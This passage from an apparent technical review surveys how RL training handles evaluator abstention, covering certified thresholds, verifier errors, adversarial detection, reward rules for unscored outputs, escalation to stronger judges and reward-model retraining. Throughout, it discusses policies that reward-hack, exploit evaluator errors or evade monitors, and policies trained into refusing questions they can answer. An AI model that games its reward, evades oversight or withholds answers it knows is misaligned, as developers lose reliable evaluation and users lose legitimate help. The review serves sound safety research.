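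Khosravi and Huo tested the method on five models that they updated between rounds. No run exceeded its target, and the method released at least half of the outputs. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the targets were loose and the 20 runs per model used reshuffled versions of one stream of outputs, which removes much of the drift. In one case the target was 30%, but the model failed only 28.5% of the time without abstention. On 16 streams ordered to be difficult, the method never exceeded the target. However, it released nothing on nine of them, despite the abstract's claim that it avoids total refusal in every test.

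Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, test certified thresholds on models that choose among listed options, much as an LLM judge chooses a verdict. Each familiar kind of input has its own threshold, and unfamiliar inputs get a stricter one. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen, so they count how often the error rate exceeds its target. With a 10% target, this happened in 4 of 27 tests for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 6 of 27 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller model answered 33% of the shifted inputs and the larger one answered 60%. With a 5% target, the error rate never exceeded the target, but only because the models abstained on nearly everything.

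*SHIFT-JEV* measures familiarity using only the text of the question. With the correct option removed from the list, every possible answer was wrong, yet the system classified none of these inputs as unfamiliar and abstained on only about 40% of them. An evaluator with the same design would be poorly suited to reinforcement learning, where the responses change but the prompts may not.

Every detector based on confidence or embeddings also missed changes in how often each option was correct. Counting the model's choices revealed the change in 95 to 99% of streams. An evaluator could monitor its acceptance rate in the same way, though that rate also rises when the policy improves.

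Saeed and colleagues then adapted the models to new tasks and certified new thresholds using 160 labelled examples for each. The smaller model's error rate on its original tasks was 11.6%, above the 10% target. All the shifts came from fixed datasets, so the results do not show how the thresholds would perform against a policy trained to exploit them.

### Could the training record reveal the errors?

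Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in which the verifier accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones. They ask whether a developer could use the record of a training run to recognise the wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. The record contains the prompts, outputs and verdicts, and anything computed from them, including the policy's parameters.

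The same verifier could be used in two cases, one where every output it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. The policy earns the same rewards in both, so the training records follow the same distribution. An alarm based only on the training record therefore goes off equally often whether or not the verifier accepts wrong outputs.

For the same reason, no method is guaranteed to identify which accepted outputs are wrong, even if the developer knows that some are. Similarly, no correction based on the record is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct outputs. If the correct and incorrect accepted outputs were swapped, the record would look the same, but a correction that had reduced errors would instead reduce correct outputs.

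Wang and colleagues' LLM agent used training logs to find when reward hacking began, but it also had its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like. Their result does not contradict the proof, which uses no such knowledge and so allows any accepted output to be the correct one, even a page of repeated headings. A detector of unfamiliar outputs also relies on the assumption that these outputs are more likely to be misjudged, which cannot be confirmed from the record. Rejectron's guarantee depends on true labels and a limited class of possible rules.

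Audits supply some of the missing information. In an audit, someone determines whether an accepted output is really correct. Moya and colleagues then add a correction to each training update:

$$u=-\lambda P_\perp\nabla p_H$$

Here $p_H$ is the probability that the policy produces one of the audited errors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. $P_\perp$ removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted output is either correct or an error, so any probability removed from the errors then goes to correct outputs. The proof assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy can produce and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for errors.

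They tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing all accepted outputs raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

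The result for a quarter is more useful, because a developer who audits every accepted output could use the audits as the reward. However, the task suited auditing because it had one main exploit, which made up 30% of the examples used for fine-tuning beforehand, so even a small sample of audits would have found it. A task with many rare exploits would be much harder to cover with audits.

Early audits may matter most, because in simpler simulations the outcome depended on the initial share of errors among accepted outputs. With a 10% share, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

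### Is detection easier than classification?

Noticing that an input is suspicious is often nearly as hard as scoring it correctly, as Florian Tramèr shows in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). He considers an attacker who changes an input by at most a distance $\epsilon$ without changing its correct label.

Suppose a classifier with a detector labels ordinary inputs correctly without flagging them and, for any change of up to $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or flags the input. We can then build a second classifier that never abstains and gives the right label for any change of up to $\epsilon/2$. Given a changed input, the second classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector does not flag, and returns the first classifier's label for that input. The search always succeeds because the original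 input is within range and is not flagged. Any input it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the label must be right.

The search is far too slow to use, but it provides a way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. More likely, the detectors had not been tested against a strong enough attack.

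The argument covers small changes that preserve the correct label, such as a slight rewording that raises an evaluator's score. A policy can also rewrite an answer completely, and some of its exploits may be crude enough to detect easily. Rejectron is consistent with the argument because its guarantee applies to a batch of inputs it has already seen, while Tramèr's construction needs a fixed detector that works for every possible change.

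### What an imperfect detector achieves

Suppose the earlier evaluator, which overrates one bad output in 1,000, is given a detector that flags 95% of the bad outputs and none of the ordinary ones. The evaluator abstains on flagged outputs, and best-of-n sampling discards them. This leaves one bad output in 20,000.

| | No detector | 95% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size with the best average gold score | about 80 | about 1,100 |
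| Average gold score at that size | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Sample size with a 40% chance of selecting a bad output | 512 | about 10,240 |
| KL from the formula at that size (nats) | 5.2 | 8.2 |

The detector is clearly worthwhile at a fixed sample size. It also allows 20 times as many samples before the risk reaches the same level, but that is only three more nats of optimisation pressure. With exponential reweighting at $\beta=0.1$, bad outputs would make up half of the policy's outputs at a score advantage of 0.99 points, compared with 0.69 without the detector. A detector that missed one bad output in 1,000 would raise that advantage only to about 1.4 points.

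The table assumes that the detector misses each bad output independently. If it instead missed every bad output on 5% of prompts and none on the others, best-of-n could select a bad output on at most 5% of prompts, however many samples it used.

In reinforcement learning, dependent misses are more dangerous. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of bad output, and the detector always catches 19 of them and always misses the other. It catches 95% of the starting policy's bad outputs, but the only bad outputs that training rewards are the kind it misses. As that kind becomes more common, the share of bad outputs that the detector catches falls towards zero.

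## What reward an unscored output receives

When an evaluator abstains during best-of-n sampling, the developer can discard the output and choose among the others. Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt because methods such as GRPO compare each output's reward with those of the rest of its group. Unless a better evaluator supplies the missing score, the developer has to drop the output or assign it a reward. That reward can be the lowest one, a fixed middle value, the group's mean, or a provisional score lowered to account for its uncertainty.

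### One group, five rules

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question. The evaluator accepts three, which earn a reward of 1, rejects three, which earn 0, and abstains on two. For the rule based on uncertainty, suppose that the evaluator has a provisional score of 0.8 for each unscored answer and that the developer subtracts 0.5, leaving 0.3. The advantages are:

| Rule for the two unscored answers | Accepted | Rejected | Unscored |
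|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward (0) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Mean of the scored answers (0.5) | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Drop them | +1.00 | −1.00 | none |
| Score reduced by uncertainty (0.3) | +1.25 | −1.02 | −0.34 |

The fixed reward and the mean agree only because the evaluator happened to accept half of the answers it scored.

Giving unscored answers the mean reward is almost the same as dropping them. Two extra values at the mean reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.43, which raises the other answers' advantages by 15%. But if the developer averages the loss over the remaining answers, dropping two raises each scored answer's weight from an eighth to a sixth, an increase of a third, which outweighs that 15%. The two methods also differ in the KL penalty, which the original GRPO applies as a separate term in the loss. An answer with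 zero advantage therefore still pulls the model back towards the reference model, whereas a dropped answer contributes nothing.

### What happens to the unscored outputs?

Suppose, as an idealisation, that each update changes an output's log probability in proportion to its advantage, and that the policy starts with the proportions in the example, where a quarter of outputs are unscored. If unscored outputs receive the mean reward or are dropped, accepted outputs gradually replace rejected ones, and training ends with 75% accepted outputs and the same 25% unscored. If unscored outputs receive the lowest reward, they disappear along with the rejected ones.

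If the unscored outputs were all tricks that the evaluator would have accepted, scoring them would have let them grow to 40% of the total. The neutral rules hold them at 25%, and the lowest reward removes them. If they were all correct answers in an unfamiliar form, growth to 40% would have been desirable, and the lowest reward would have removed correct answers that made up a quarter of the policy's original outputs.

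Under a neutral rule, the evaluator's acceptance rate can also overstate progress. By the end of the idealised run, the evaluator accepts every output it scores but leaves a quarter of the policy's outputs unscored. A developer who tracks only the average score would see a perfect result, so they also need to track coverage, the share of outputs that the evaluator scores.

Neutral rules also lose much of the training signal when coverage is low. If a group has only one scored output, there is nothing to compare it with, so its advantage is zero. If an evaluator scores 20% of outputs at random, half of all groups of eight will contain fewer than two scores. In many of the other groups, all the verdicts will be identical, which also gives no training signal. Giving unscored outputs the lowest reward preserves a signal in such groups, since a single accepted answer among seven unscored ones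 has an advantage of +2.65. But the update then rewards that answer mainly because the evaluator could score it.

### When a fixed reward attracts the policy

A fixed reward is neutral only when it equals the average of the scored outputs. If the evaluator abstains on two outputs in a group of twelve, accepts two and rejects eight, the scored outputs average 0.2. A fixed reward of 0.5 then gives the unscored outputs an advantage of +0.65, and the policy learns to produce more of them. If the evaluator had accepted eight and rejected two, the average would be 0.8 and the unscored outputs' advantage would be −0.65. The same reward therefore encourages unscorable outputs on hard questions and discourages them on easy ones, and a question can go from hard to easy as the policy improves.

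A smaller reward for unscored outputs doesn't necessarily reduce their advantage. If the evaluator rejects six of eight outputs and abstains on two, the unscored outputs have an advantage of +1.73 whether they receive 0.5 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. Yue and Vance encountered this when they varied the reward for "I don't know", and left out the division in those runs. Without it, the two rewards would give advantages of 0.375 and 0.0075. Giving unscored outputs the mean reward of the scored outputs, which is zero here, avoids the problem.

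How long the attraction lasts depends on whether the policy can find outputs that earn more. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a closely related choice. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can test. If it answers "correct", it always receives a fixed reward $b$, because the checker cannot confirm that answer. A working counterexample earns $r$ and a failed one earns nothing. If a fraction $p$ of the model's counterexamples work, answering "buggy" pays more on average when

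$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

With $r=1$ and $b=0.5$, the model needs a success rate above 50% for checked answers to earn more on average than unchecked ones. On a buggy program where its success rate is below 50%, the update favours the false, unchecked answer.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, covering logic problems, two code models and a mathematics task with an option to abstain. They computed advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. No run above the threshold ended with the policy giving the unchecked answer almost everywhere. Some runs slightly below the threshold also recovered, because the policy got better at the checkable task before it stopped attempting it. At a ratio of 0.95 on the simpler logic problems, all four runs first moved towards the unchecked answer and then returned. In four comparison runs, the reward was a lottery with the same initial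 average. Better answers could not raise that average, and all four runs collapsed.

Giving a relatively low reward for the unchecked answer also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, because they had learned to look for bugs everywhere. Similarly, if a developer rewards unscorable outputs too little, a policy may learn to write something scorable where the right answer is hard to score.

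The timing of the reward also mattered. On the harder logic problems, runs that began with a high ratio and then dropped to 0.92 still gave the checkable answer at least 67% of the time when it was right. Runs that used 0.92 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. A fixed reward for unscored outputs may therefore do less harm if the developer introduces it after the policy has learned to get more reward from scored ones. The comparison is imperfect because the model in these experiments always had information identifying the answer that would go unchecked. A policy facing an abstaining evaluator would first have to learn what makes an output unscorable.

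### An analogy with policies that refuse

Experiments on policies that earn a reward for refusing to answer suggest how far optimisation could push a policy towards unscored outputs. They are only an analogy, because in them the policy abstains and the evaluator scores every output.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse a reward of 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under Chow's rule, a policy should answer when its probability of being correct exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 82% for $\lambda=4.5$. But training can lead the policy to abstain on every question, including those it would answer correctly.

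To see why, let $P$ be the probability that the policy answers, and let $v$ be its log-odds, with $v_0$ their value before training. If $q$ is the chance that the answer is correct, an update changes $v$ in proportion to

$$P(1-P)\left[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\right]$$

The last term is the KL penalty's pull towards the original policy. As the policy answers less often, $P(1-P)$ shrinks, which weakens this pull as much as the reward's. The penalty's pull is therefore weakest when the policy has drifted furthest. The factor is about 0.01 at an answer rate of 1%, compared with 0.11 at 88%.

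A policy with a separate $v$ for every question would not collapse in this way, because it would settle near the correct decision for each one. A policy can collapse when questions share parameters, because losses on hard questions then also make it less willing to answer easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like improvement. According to Che and colleagues, within ten training steps a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. The mathematical results cover simplified policies, and whether they extend to an ordinary transformer remains an open question.

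GRPO's normalisation worsens the problem once answers become rare. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven refusals, the answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The policy then learns to answer whenever its chance of being correct is above 50%, although the developer intended a threshold of 82%.

The analogous risk with an abstaining evaluator is that unscorable outputs become a safe option whenever their fixed reward exceeds the average reward for trying to answer. If the policy learned a general style that makes the evaluator abstain, it could carry that style over to questions it had been answering well. Che and colleagues avoid the problem by making the policy answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only after training. For an evaluator, giving unscored outputs the group's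 mean reward or dropping them would remove the safe fixed reward. Their work does not test whether a policy would learn to provoke abstentions.

### Making the unfamiliar the worst case

Some methods penalise unfamiliar choices heavily. *MOReL* (2020), by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, does this in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from recorded experience without trying new actions in the real environment. The method trains several models to predict what happens after each action, and classifies a combination of state and action as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the simulator used for training, an unknown combination leads to a halt state that has a very low reward and that the policy cannot leave.

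The policy therefore gains nothing from actions whose outcomes the models might overrate. The models should be nearly right about known actions. A policy's performance in the simulator is then approximately a lower bound on its performance in reality, provided that the detector recognises the unknown actions. If all the models made the same error about an action, the detector would treat that action as known.

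If unscored outputs received the halt reward, which is lower than the reward for an ordinary failure, a policy that learns by comparing outputs within a group would learn to prefer familiar wrong answers to unfamiliar ones that might be right. In the original group of eight, unscored outputs earning −1 would have an advantage of −1.44, while rejected answers would have an advantage of −0.16. In a group with six rejected answers and two unscored ones, the rejected answers would have a positive advantage of 0.58.

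Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply a similar idea to individual tokens. They call a token supported if it could follow the preceding text in the reward model's training data. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, and $\mu(a\mid s)$ the probability of that token in the training data. The method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, estimates the future reward from choosing the token as

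$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]&\text{if }\mu(a\mid s)>0\\[4pt]Q_{\min}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding the token, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Unsupported tokens get $Q_{\min}$, the value of receiving the worst possible reward at every step, and supported tokens get the value from the usual formula. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, the method doesn't change their estimated values. An ordinary KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages familiar outputs that the reward model could score accurately but that the starting policy rarely produced.

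To estimate $\mu$, Dai and colleagues keep the language-model layer that is normally removed from a reward model and train it on the same preference data. One model can then produce both the reward and the token probabilities with little extra computation. This model gives every token a probability above zero, so in practice the test needs a cut-off.

The proxy's scores were more reliable for responses that contained only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues compared responses written during training with responses from the starting policy, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The proxy ranked the better response higher 75.91% of the time when all tokens were supported, but 58.10% of the time when the responses contained unsupported tokens. The share of responses with unsupported tokens grew as ordinary training continued.

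They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The gold score kept rising with their method and reached a higher level than with PPO, a KL penalty or ensembles of four reward models, most of which led to overoptimisation. Their method also worked at KL divergences where the ordinary KL penalty had failed, which supports the view that distance from the starting policy is a poor measure of which outputs a reward model can score reliably.

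Dai and colleagues prove that their method converges to the policy with the highest reward model score among those that use only supported tokens. But the reward model still misjudged almost a quarter of the supported comparisons, and the proof does not rule out a policy that exploits those errors. Individually plausible tokens can also form a response quite unlike anything in the data. Dai and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response. Every choice would then look equally bad, and the method would give the policy no direction.

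### What rejection in doubt teaches

Yue and Vance's study gives the clearest evidence of what can happen when a policy receives the lowest reward for correct answers that an evaluator doubts. Their policies earned a reward of 1 for an answer that the judge accepted, 0 for one that it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states accepted an answer only if it put the probability of correctness above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, for example, because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96. Many of its rejections were of answers it was unsure about, rather than answers it considered wrong.

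Yue and Vance made the judge strict because, at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer almost everything. But the stricter judge accepted only 35% of the answers, so it rejected many correct ones, including 56% of those from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

The twelve correct answers belonged to a training set of 750 questions. The policy was then tested on new questions that it could answer before training. It refused 98% of the 187 questions about capitals of former states, but 1% of those about capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave the right capital for 94% of the former-state questions it had refused, which shows that it had learned to withhold the answers without forgetting them.

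To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. With none of the twelve rejected, the policy refused to name 31% of the former-state capitals it knew. Rejecting four raised this to 85%, and rejecting all twelve raised it to 97%. They repeated the test with a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Changing the twelve verdicts from acceptance to rejection raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

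The second test also shows that overall figures can easily hide the loss. The policies abstained on 8% of all new questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them. Their reward, measured with the answer key on a scale from 0 to 100, fell only from 74.1 to 71.4. A developer monitoring abstention would have seen a slight improvement while the policy was losing nearly a whole category. Across the main experiments, policies trained by strict judges refused about as many known answers as policies trained with equally strict random rejections, but their refusals were concentrated in the kinds of question that the judges doubted.

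Combining judges did not prevent this. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. The two policies trained on that vote declined to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they could name before. Although the judges came from different developers, they rejected many of the same answers, so the majority vote usually rejected them too.

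The pattern of the rejections mattered as well as their number. Rejecting 80% of the correct answers to visible types of question raised refusals on new questions of those types by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by only 10. Rejecting answers to a random half of the questions within each type had almost no effect on refusals of similar new questions. But scattered rejections can still make a policy refuse more overall. On one dataset, 37 to 39% of correct answers were rejected because their wording did not match the answer key, and in four of six runs a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to say "I don't know" to everything.

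These judges rejected answers instead of abstaining, so the experiments do not directly measure the effect of abstention. But the policy is trained only on the reward. If an evaluator abstains on a correct answer and the developer gives it the lowest reward, the update is the same as if the evaluator had rejected it. Abstentions concentrated in one category should therefore do the same damage as rejections concentrated there.

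Suppose a group contains six answers of "Rome" and two of "I don't know", and each "I don't know" earns 0.5. If the evaluator abstains on "Rome" and the developer assigns it 0, each "I don't know" has an advantage of +1.73 and each "Rome" has an advantage of −0.58. If the developer instead drops the six "Rome" answers, or gives them the mean of the two remaining rewards, all the advantages are zero, so the group doesn't train the policy to refuse or to keep answering.

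Yue and Vance did not test dropping doubtful answers from training. This would remove one source of pressure to refuse, but it might not protect a category completely, because refusal learned on other questions can spread to it. Their policy still refused 31% of the questions about former-state capitals when the strict grader accepted all twelve training answers. The results also come from short factual questions and policies with an easy way to refuse. Without that option, a policy might replace the doubted answers with wrong ones.

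The lowest reward does not always have such severe effects. In another experiment, Yue and Vance built the grader from the policy's own answers before training. If at least 20 of 32 samples agreed on an answer, the grader treated it as correct. Otherwise it rejected every answer and rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way refused just 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. Averaged over six combinations of policy and dataset, their true reward was within 0.2 points of that achieved by training with the real answer key. The grader still gave no reward for doubtful answers, but it treated answers as doubtful when the policy itself had been uncertain. Requiring all 32 samples to agree raised the refusal rates for known capitals to 24% and 59%. The best cut-off also varied between datasets, and finding it required some labelled answers.

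A developer can look for this problem before training. Yue and Vance recommend scoring the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and counting rejections by kind of question. The same count would work for abstentions. If most of the doubtful answers come from one kind of question, giving them the lowest reward is likely to make the policy give up on that kind.

However, dropping flagged outputs may not discourage real exploits enough. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that interventions that pass more of a monitor's signal to the policy suppress more reward hacking but fail more often through evasion. This trade-off is a reason to weigh penalties against dropping flagged outputs.

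### Reducing the score instead

A reduced score keeps some of the evaluator's information. If two unscored answers have provisional scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and the same uncertainty, subtracting a penalty still ranks the first above the second. Giving both the lowest reward, giving both the mean, or dropping them would discard that difference. But a trick's provisional score can be high enough to outweigh the penalty. Subtracting the same amount from every output in a group also has no effect, as with the penalty on prediction error.

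Developers can also multiply the reward by a measure of confidence, but this needs more care than subtracting a penalty, which always lowers the reward. Halving a reward of 4 lowers it to 2, while halving a reward of −4 raises it to −2. Since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, multiplying might punish uncertainty on one prompt and reward it on another.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the influence of a reward when either of two signals is high. One is the disagreement $\sigma_m$ among several networks that estimate the value of an action, and the other is the disagreement $\sigma_h$ among annotators about its reward. The method assumes that

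$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lvert\hat r-r^*\rvert\,\right]\le f(\sigma_m,\sigma_h)$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $r^*$ is the true one, and $f$ rises with both kinds of uncertainty. In other words, a large error must show up as disagreement somewhere. This would fail for the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward-model ensembles, where every member overrated the same response.

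The annotators' disagreement is aleatoric, meaning that more data would not remove it, so the discount also applies to familiar matters of taste. That may be sensible when a developer wants the policy to avoid controversial choices.

Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than the comparison methods, and almost no safety violations with 10 to 30% noise added to the annotations. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators. There, a researcher can estimate the value of every action many times and define exactly what counts as hacking. The result is encouraging for uncertainty as a training signal, but it is weak evidence about language models, whose possible outputs are far more varied.

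### Falling back on another reward

Sometimes an evaluator can tell that an agent completed a long task successfully but not which of its actions made the difference. Ordinary GRPO gives every action in the attempt the same advantage. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refines this for tasks in which a program checks several facts, such as whether an agent booked the right flight and stayed within budget.

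Their method traces each fact back to the actions that established it. If the record shows which action changed the booking, for instance, that action can receive extra credit or blame. For action $t$ in attempt $i$, the final advantage is

$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(C_{i,t},-c,c)$$

where $A_i$ is the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, $C_{i,t}$ is the correction for that action, and $c$ limits its size. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the method abstains by setting the correction to zero. The action then keeps the ordinary advantage.

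Before training, the method abstained in 8.1% of cases for household tasks in a text-based environment and 11.6% for tasks on a simulated shopping site. On two sets of customer-service tasks, where the program checked more facts, it abstained in 14.3% and 15.8% of cases. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the complete method succeeded on 93.7% of the household tasks and 83.6% of the shopping tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Giving credit without requiring a recorded link between action and fact reduced success to 89.2% and 78.7%. Random links were hardly better than GRPO. These comparisons suggest that withholding unsupported credit helps, although none changes only the abstention rule.

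Leaving the ordinary advantage in place works well because it comes from a program that has already checked the outcome. A developer could do the same when unit tests check whether code works and an LLM judge adds a bonus for readability. If the judge abstained, the tests would still supply a reward. The bonus would need to average zero within the group, or losing it would act as a penalty. When the evaluator abstains on the outcome itself, there is no ordinary advantage to use.

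## Sending unscored outputs to a stronger evaluator or a person

Instead of choosing a substitute reward, a developer can obtain the missing score elsewhere. Escalation works as a loop:

1. The evaluator scores the outputs it is confident about and abstains on the rest.
2. A stronger evaluator or a person judges the rest.
3. The policy's update uses both sets of scores.
4. The developer adds the new verdicts to the evaluator's training data and retrains it.

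The third step corrects the current update. The fourth should make the evaluator abstain less often on similar outputs later.

### Asking a stronger judge during training

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the first three steps in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 human comparisons. The model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the difference between the responses' rewards. A single score includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which cancels in the difference, so uncertainty about the difference is easier to interpret.

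To estimate that uncertainty, they use a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, which needs only one model and one pass per pair:

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of features computed from the model's embedding of the pair, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The matrix $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs cover well, so $u$ is close to 1 for a familiar pair and higher for an unfamiliar one. A small predicted difference alone does not trigger escalation, because it may reflect divided human opinion, which a better judge cannot resolve.

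When $u$ exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which prefers one response or declares a tie. A tie counts as a difference of 0. A preference counts as a difference of $\pm\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\tilde p_{ij}$ is the difference between responses $i$ and $j$ from whichever evaluator judged them, the advantage in a group of $K$ responses is

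$$A_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\tilde p_{ij}$$

Suppose the reward model scores a response one point above each of three others, so its advantage is 1. If one of those pairs goes to the judge, and the judge picks the other response, that pair's difference becomes −2.9 at $\epsilon=0.05$ and the advantage falls to −0.3. A single verdict from the judge can outweigh two from the reward model, so the judge's mistakes are harmful too.

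On two benchmarks for reward models, Xu and colleagues compared sending the most uncertain pairs with sending the same number at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

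On their own, the reward model scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, and the judge scored 92.3% and 88.1%. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so on RewardBench, sending it the most uncertain 24.1% took as long as sending a random 42.5%, but accuracy was still higher, at 90.6% compared with 89.1%. On RM-Bench, however, the system remained six points below the judge alone even when it sent 44% of pairs. The pairs it didn't send must have included many that the reward model confidently misjudged and the judge would have got right.

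They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The results for the first two benchmarks in the table are win rates, and those for AlpacaEval 2.0 are adjusted for length. MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Share | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
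| Uncertain | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Escalation helped by only one or two points. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gave a worse Arena-Hard result than sending none, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. This may be chance, or it may come from mixing the judge's large fixed differences with the reward model's smaller ones.

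Training also produced fewer unfamiliar pairs than the benchmarks. At a threshold of 1.30, the system escalated 9% of pairs during training, compared with 42 to 44% on the benchmarks. The policy may not have changed enough to test escalation against strong optimisation. The reward model was not trained on the judge's verdicts, so the system would have to keep escalating the same kind of pair. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on those verdicts as a next step.

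### Retraining the evaluator

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of retraining a reward model. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the answers in place of human annotators. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on these comparisons and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps.

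After one round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance, provided the policy restarted from the original model each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round, mostly in the first three. Retraining also moved the gap further from the starting policy, but in all four rounds the distributions of proxy and gold scores still moved apart at high KL divergence.

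Training each proxy on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones, even though the older comparisons came from earlier policies. More data generally helps a reward model, and a policy that restarts from the original model will produce some of the earlier kinds of output again. However, training the proxy takes more compute with each round.

Restarting the policy also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's outputs had become less varied, so the improved reward model had few distinct outputs to choose between. Retraining the evaluator may therefore come too late if the policy has already learned an exploit thoroughly.

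Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons on the policy's ordinary outputs, whether or not the proxy was uncertain about them. A developer who labels only escalated outputs, by contrast, will never correct the evaluator's confident mistakes. Labelling a random sample of the outputs the evaluator did score would reveal some of those mistakes, much as audits did in Moya and colleagues' digit task.

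### An evaluator that follows the policy

Retraining the whole reward model after every policy update takes too long. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep most of the reward model fixed and feed it the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy learns. After each policy update, they train only the scoring head and a small attention module that reads those states.

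The method uses no new outside labels. In each group, it treats the reward model's highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trains on that pair. Another loss term favours scores that put one response well ahead of the rest.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining the scoring head the same way but without the policy's hidden states gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states evidently carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

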